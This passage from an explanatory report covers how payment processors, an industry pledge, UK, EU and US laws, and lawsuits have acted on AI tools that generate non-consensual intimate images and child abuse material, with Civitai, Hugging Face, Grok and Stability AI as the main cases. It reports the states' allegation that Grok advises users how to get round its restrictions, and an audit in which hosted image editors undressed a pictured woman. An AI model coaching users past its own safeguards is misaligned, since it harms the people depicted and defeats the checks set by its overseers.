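Civitai sells an on-site currency that users spend on generating images, so it needs a company to process card payments. Under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped paying creators for content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May.

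The day before that deadline, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also mentions stricter regulation, including the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week.

This is unusually good evidence of what changed a company's behaviour, because Civitai gave the reason itself and the dates fit. The Take It Down Act didn't require a ban this broad, since it covers the publication of images, not models that can generate them. Journalists had also written about abuse on Civitai repeatedly without getting the same result. Still, Civitai had a motive to blame outsiders for a rule that its users would dislike, and the payment companies' influence is hard to separate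 from that of the Act, which may have worried those companies too.

Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, also gave in to pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that the site "temporarily" restricted models and posts related to pornography or real celebrities.

### What happened to the banned models

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the production of abusive images "at least temporarily". Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used their list to trace more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them under generic names.

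About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on one other site. The share that still exists may be higher, since the reporter could have missed some re-uploads and people may have kept other models privately. The re-uploaded models were harder to find, because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name no longer led to them. This probably stopped some casual users, but not those who had organised the re-uploading.

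Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but its policy did not explicitly ban models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that the company's executives had written an article calling sexual deepfakes a "massively harmful practice".

A year after the ban, Hugging Face had a more serious problem with Spaces, the small applications it also hosts, which let people use a model through a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit from summer 2026, found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the output.

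In a separate test, AI Forensics asked nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. These Spaces run on servers rather than on users' own computers, so a safety classifier could have blocked the results even where the underlying model had open weights. Two days after WIRED reported the findings, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children.

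Civitai's ban did not remove all suspicious models from its site either. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for terms often associated with sexual abuse imagery and found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. These results are a reason to inspect the models, but a suggestive name doesn't prove what a model is for.

A change in a developer's terms had a more direct effect. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited using its models to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its image generator on 30 July, the day before the change. The new terms were a nominal safeguard against someone running a downloaded copy at home, but a company with a business to protect had a reason to obey them.

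### A pledge on child safety

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, announced commitments for preventing AI-generated CSAM. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, consider child safety before releasing a model, and report on their progress. Kamachee and colleagues cite the accompanying guidance among the sources that treat removing sexual content from training data as a key defence.

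It is hard to tell whether the pledge changed what the companies did, because a company may not describe its precautions when it releases a model. In 2025, after signing, Stability AI released Stable Virtual Camera, an open-weight video model. Kamachee and colleagues found that the model's licence prohibited NCII, but its technical report did not mention filtering sexual content, testing for it, or releasing the model in stages. Stability AI may have done some of these things without mentioning them in the report.

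The pledge also concerns children, so it gave companies little reason to protect adults. When Civitai banned models of real people, its notice mentioned payment partners and legislation but not the pledge.

### Laws on publishing images

The Take It Down Act regulates what happens after someone has made an image. It prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images, whether real or deepfaked, of minors or of adults who haven't consented (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Websites and apps that host users' content must also provide a way to report such images and remove them within 48 hours. That duty became enforceable in May 2026.

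Some websites seem to have responded to the American deadline. On 11 May 2026 Fanvue, a subscription site for online creators, announced that it would remove reported images within 48 hours and take reasonable steps to stop people uploading them again (Fanvue, *New Policy*, 2026). The deadline is a likely reason, but Britain had passed a similar requirement twelve days earlier.

Faster removal matters a great deal to the person in the picture, but the Act does not require developers to make such pictures harder to generate. Some state laws go further. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 applies to developers that lack reasonable safeguards. California can act against those who help make the images. In January 2026, its attorney general ordered xAI to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation and gave the company five days to explain what it was doing (California Attorney General's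 Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

### Bans on undressing tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It criminalises "nudification" tools, requires companies to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, and exposes technology executives to new liability, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes another offence, which covers AI models "optimised to create CSAM".

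The law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (July 2026) that only certain provisions of the Act had taken effect on 29 June. The offence for optimised models is also narrow. It can cover a model that someone has fine-tuned for abuse, including one with open weights, but not a general image generator capable of the same thing, because that generator is not "optimised" for it.

The European Union's ban comes closer to requiring safeguards before release. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes three things that it prohibits:

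- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of generating NCII or CSAM;
- putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent this;
- using a system to create such material.

The rule on missing safety measures applies where the abuse is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. It could therefore cover a general image editor whose developer never intended it for abuse. "Reproducible" presumably excludes results that nobody can repeat.

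Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will enforce the ban. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, it covers images, video and audio showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities. Many of the pictures that Grok made in January showed women in bikinis, and this wording leaves it unclear whether those count.

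It is also unclear how the ban would apply to open models. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so publishing a model's weights is not in itself a defence. But a regulator would have to decide which safety measures are adequate when users can alter the model. If those measures include filtering the training data, the ban could affect decisions that developers make months before release. If a bundled safety classifier is enough, developers could comply by including the same protection that Stable Diffusion users switched off in 2022.

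The European Commission did not include the ban in its November 2025 proposal. EU governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament proposed a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Grok scandal came in between and probably explains the change.

### Did legal pressure change Grok?

xAI restricted Grok in two steps, on 8 and 14 January 2026. California's letter is dated 16 January, and 35 attorneys general wrote a week after that, so neither letter can have caused those restrictions.

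Legal pressure may still have contributed. California had announced its investigation in the week of the 14 January restrictions, and regulators elsewhere were already involved. X said it would stop users generating bikini pictures of real people only in places where this was illegal, which is hard to explain unless the law affected its decision. But the companies were also facing bad publicity worldwide, and outsiders can't measure how much each pressure mattered.

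The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images. They asked for further safeguards, including a way for X users to decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). This would have been a simple consent check for anyone with an account.

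### The states' lawsuits

In March 2026 Baltimore sued xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX under the city's consumer-protection ordinance. It asked for civil penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November. They too used existing consumer-protection laws, so they didn't have to wait for new rules about AI.

The main accusation is that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who hadn't consented, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones says in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that the case is about millions of Virginians with X accounts who were "misled by the company's false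 reassurances".

A victory on that ground might not make other products safer, because a company can avoid misleading people by promising less instead of improving its safeguards. Also, a person whose photograph someone else uploaded may never have used X or relied on any promise.

Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). If a court agrees, a developer could break Oregon's law even if it never advertised its product as safe.

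Both states want court orders and the return of any illegal gains, and Virginia also wants restitution for consumers. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends on how the courts count violations. Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. At the maximum, penalties would equal the cost of the $12 million safeguard in the earlier example after 4,800 violations in Virginia or 480 in Oregon.

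The companies blame the people who made the images. In the statement Dupré quotes, X's safety team said that users had deliberately broken the terms of service, "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had acted promptly. The Canadian investigation had already cast doubt on both points. The Record reported that the states also allege that Grok can still produce such images and advises users on how to get past its restrictions. The courts have not ruled on any of this.

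### The victims' lawsuits

Three people sued xAI in a proposed class action in California, alleging that abusers had used Grok to turn photographs of them as minors into child sexual abuse material. Two more plaintiffs joined the lawsuit in July 2026, and Stability AI was added as a defendant. One of the new plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather used a photograph of her at age 11 to make about 7,000 images.

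Plaintiffs suing Stability AI allege that it released Stable Diffusion 1.0 without adequate safeguards after training it on a dataset containing explicit material, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). They also accuse the company of weakening its later safeguards because users had complained. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says that they want damages, punitive damages and a court order. They are suing under Masha's Law, which lets people sue over sexual images of them as children, and under a federal trafficking law and state law.

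The evidence for these allegations varies in strength. The training data certainly included sexual content that Stability AI could have filtered out. But the law firm describes the dataset as one "known to contain CSAM", and the Stanford study that established this appeared sixteen months after the model's release. LAION's leaders had suspected this earlier, but that doesn't show Stability AI knew. The public evidence that the company later weakened its filtering is also indirect.

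Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The proposed class includes people whose childhood pictures someone altered with an app built on Stability AI's models. A plaintiff would have to find out which app the abuser used and which model that app was built on. With Grok, the company's own records may show who made an image.

X's user agreement could delay a separate lawsuit in San José, in which four people accuse xAI of generating sexualised images of them. xAI has asked the judge to pause the case and transfer it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The company says three plaintiffs accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use X. Their lawyers dispute this, and the fourth plaintiff is not alleged to have used X.

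xAI has also gone to court against a user. In July 2026, about a week after SC Media's report on the enlarged class action, it sued a man who had used Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (Moon does not link the two cases). Suing an offender can deter others, but it leaves the model unchanged and depends on identifying the person responsible.

Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, says the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of CSAM in the United States, found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the company had left out information about the user. If that is true, xAI blamed its users while withholding information investigators needed to find them.

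### Before release or after?

The table compares these measures on whether they act before a model's release and whether they reach models with open weights.

| Measure | Acts before release? | Reaches open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment companies' pressure on Civitai | No | Yes, on sites that need card payments |
| 2024 child-safety pledge | Yes, if companies keep it | Yes, for companies that signed |
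| Take It Down Act | No | No, only the images people publish |
| British offence for models optimised for CSAM | Before someone shares such a model | Yes, but not general-purpose ones |
| EU ban | Yes | Probably, but untested |
| Oregon's and Virginia's lawsuits | No, but they may deter others | Not in these cases |
| Class action against Stability AI | No, but it may deter others | Yes |
| xAI's lawsuit against a user | No | No |

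The measures with the clearest effects so far act after release. Among measures that act before release, the EU ban is the most promising because it is binding and can apply to a general-purpose product. A court victory over Stability AI could also change what developers do before release, because they would have to expect legal claims over models they can no longer recall.

### Lawful speech, small developers and other countries

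Civitai's ban illustrates the threat to lawful expression. It covered harmless pictures, including fan art of film characters such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Payment companies can also impose such rules in private, without a vote in a legislature or an appeal to a court.

These are good objections to banning every likeness, but weaker ones to banning sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented. The EU ban is narrower than Civitai's in this respect. Civitai said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which could eventually allow some models of real people to return. Politicians are unlikely to consent to being satirized, so a rule about sexual content suits satire of public figures better than a consent check.

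Small developers may find it harder to comply than large ones. A company with lawyers can document why its measures are adequate, while a university group might decide not to publish its model. The group may lack the resources for a staged release, but some useful measures require far fewer, such as filtering with scores that someone else has already computed. A regulator could expect less from a small research group than from a company with millions of users, though a tiny developer can still release a model that causes great harm.

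A strict rule in one place may only shift abuse to models developed elsewhere. American and European users, for example, can download Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as easily as a domestic one. The EU ban applies to systems placed on the EU market wherever the developer is based, but it is difficult to enforce against a developer with no business in the EU.

Regulators can still pressure the sites that distribute foreign models. Hugging Face and Civitai are American companies, and many people depend on them to find and run models. If these sites refused to carry models made for abuse, some users would go elsewhere, as they did in May 2025. Those users would have to find a less convenient site, and its operator would need somewhere to host the files and, if it charged for access, a company willing to process payments.
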